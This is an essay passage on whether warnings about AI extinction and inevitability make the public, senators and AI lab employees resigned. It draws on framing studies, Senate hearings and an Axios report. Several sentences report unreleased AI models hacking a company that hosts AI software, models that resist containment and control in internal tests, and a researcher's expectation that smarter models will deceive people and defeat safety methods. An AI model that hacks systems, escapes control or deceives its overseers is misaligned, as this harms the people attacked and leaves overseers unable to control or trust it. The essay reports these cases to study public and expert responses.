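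Extinction warnings may fail with a wider audience for reasons other than resignation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised them least. It suggests that people avoid reminders of death. In focus groups run by Engagious (2026), warnings that cited Musk, Altman and Amodei struck people as conjecture. For the next round, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which unreleased AI models hacked a company that hosts AI software. People found this much more persuasive. Someone who dismisses a warning as conjecture, or prefers not to think about it, has not accepted that machines will take over.

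Reading warnings about extinction doesn't seem to stop people caring about AI's present harms, according to 2025 research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich.

### Can a message make people less fatalistic?

The FrameWorks Institute, which researches how to communicate about social issues, has come closest to testing this. In its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), some participants first argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. After reading that AI finds patterns in data and is not conscious, they spoke of it as a technology people can control. The institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) therefore advises campaigners to distinguish AI from human thinking because this "reduces fatalism and fear".

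The evidence is weaker than that advice suggests. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, but these ended in March 2023 and focused on people's understanding of AI and its biases. The change from "taking over" to "humans can control" came from focus groups with a total of 36 people and from short interviews.

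The message may also make people less fatalistic for a bad reason, by leading them to think wrongly that only a conscious machine could be dangerous. They may then see less need to prevent a disaster, even though a machine might outwit its makers without being conscious, just as Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The institute's other suggestion, to explain how people design, train and use AI at every stage, avoids this problem. In its survey experiments, this explanation made people less likely to think that AI can function without humans. People also learn from it whom they would have to persuade or regulate.

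Politicians hear messages about inevitability too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which people from industry often suggested that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The paper argues that belief in inevitability made the senators' job easier, since nobody has to legislate against something that can't be stopped. Transcripts can't show whether the witnesses changed Blumenthal's mind. He still supported regulation, and in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most advanced AI. But his forecast could help to make itself true, as a developer's expectation of a race can, because a senator who thinks a pause is hopeless is unlikely to propose one.

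### Alarm inside the laboratories

The people who build the most powerful models have more reason than most to feel alarmed or resigned. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report for Axios on debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be made safe enough for the public. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

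Employees disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. They are debating whether to keep the best future models internal. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Some employees fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

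These people are frightened, but both those who want better controls and those who want training to stop are still trying to change what happens. The report doesn't show how common either view is, and employees who have given up have less reason to talk to a journalist. Those who want training to stop also have an advantage over most worried members of the public, because their companies would struggle to train the next model if enough of them refused to work on it.
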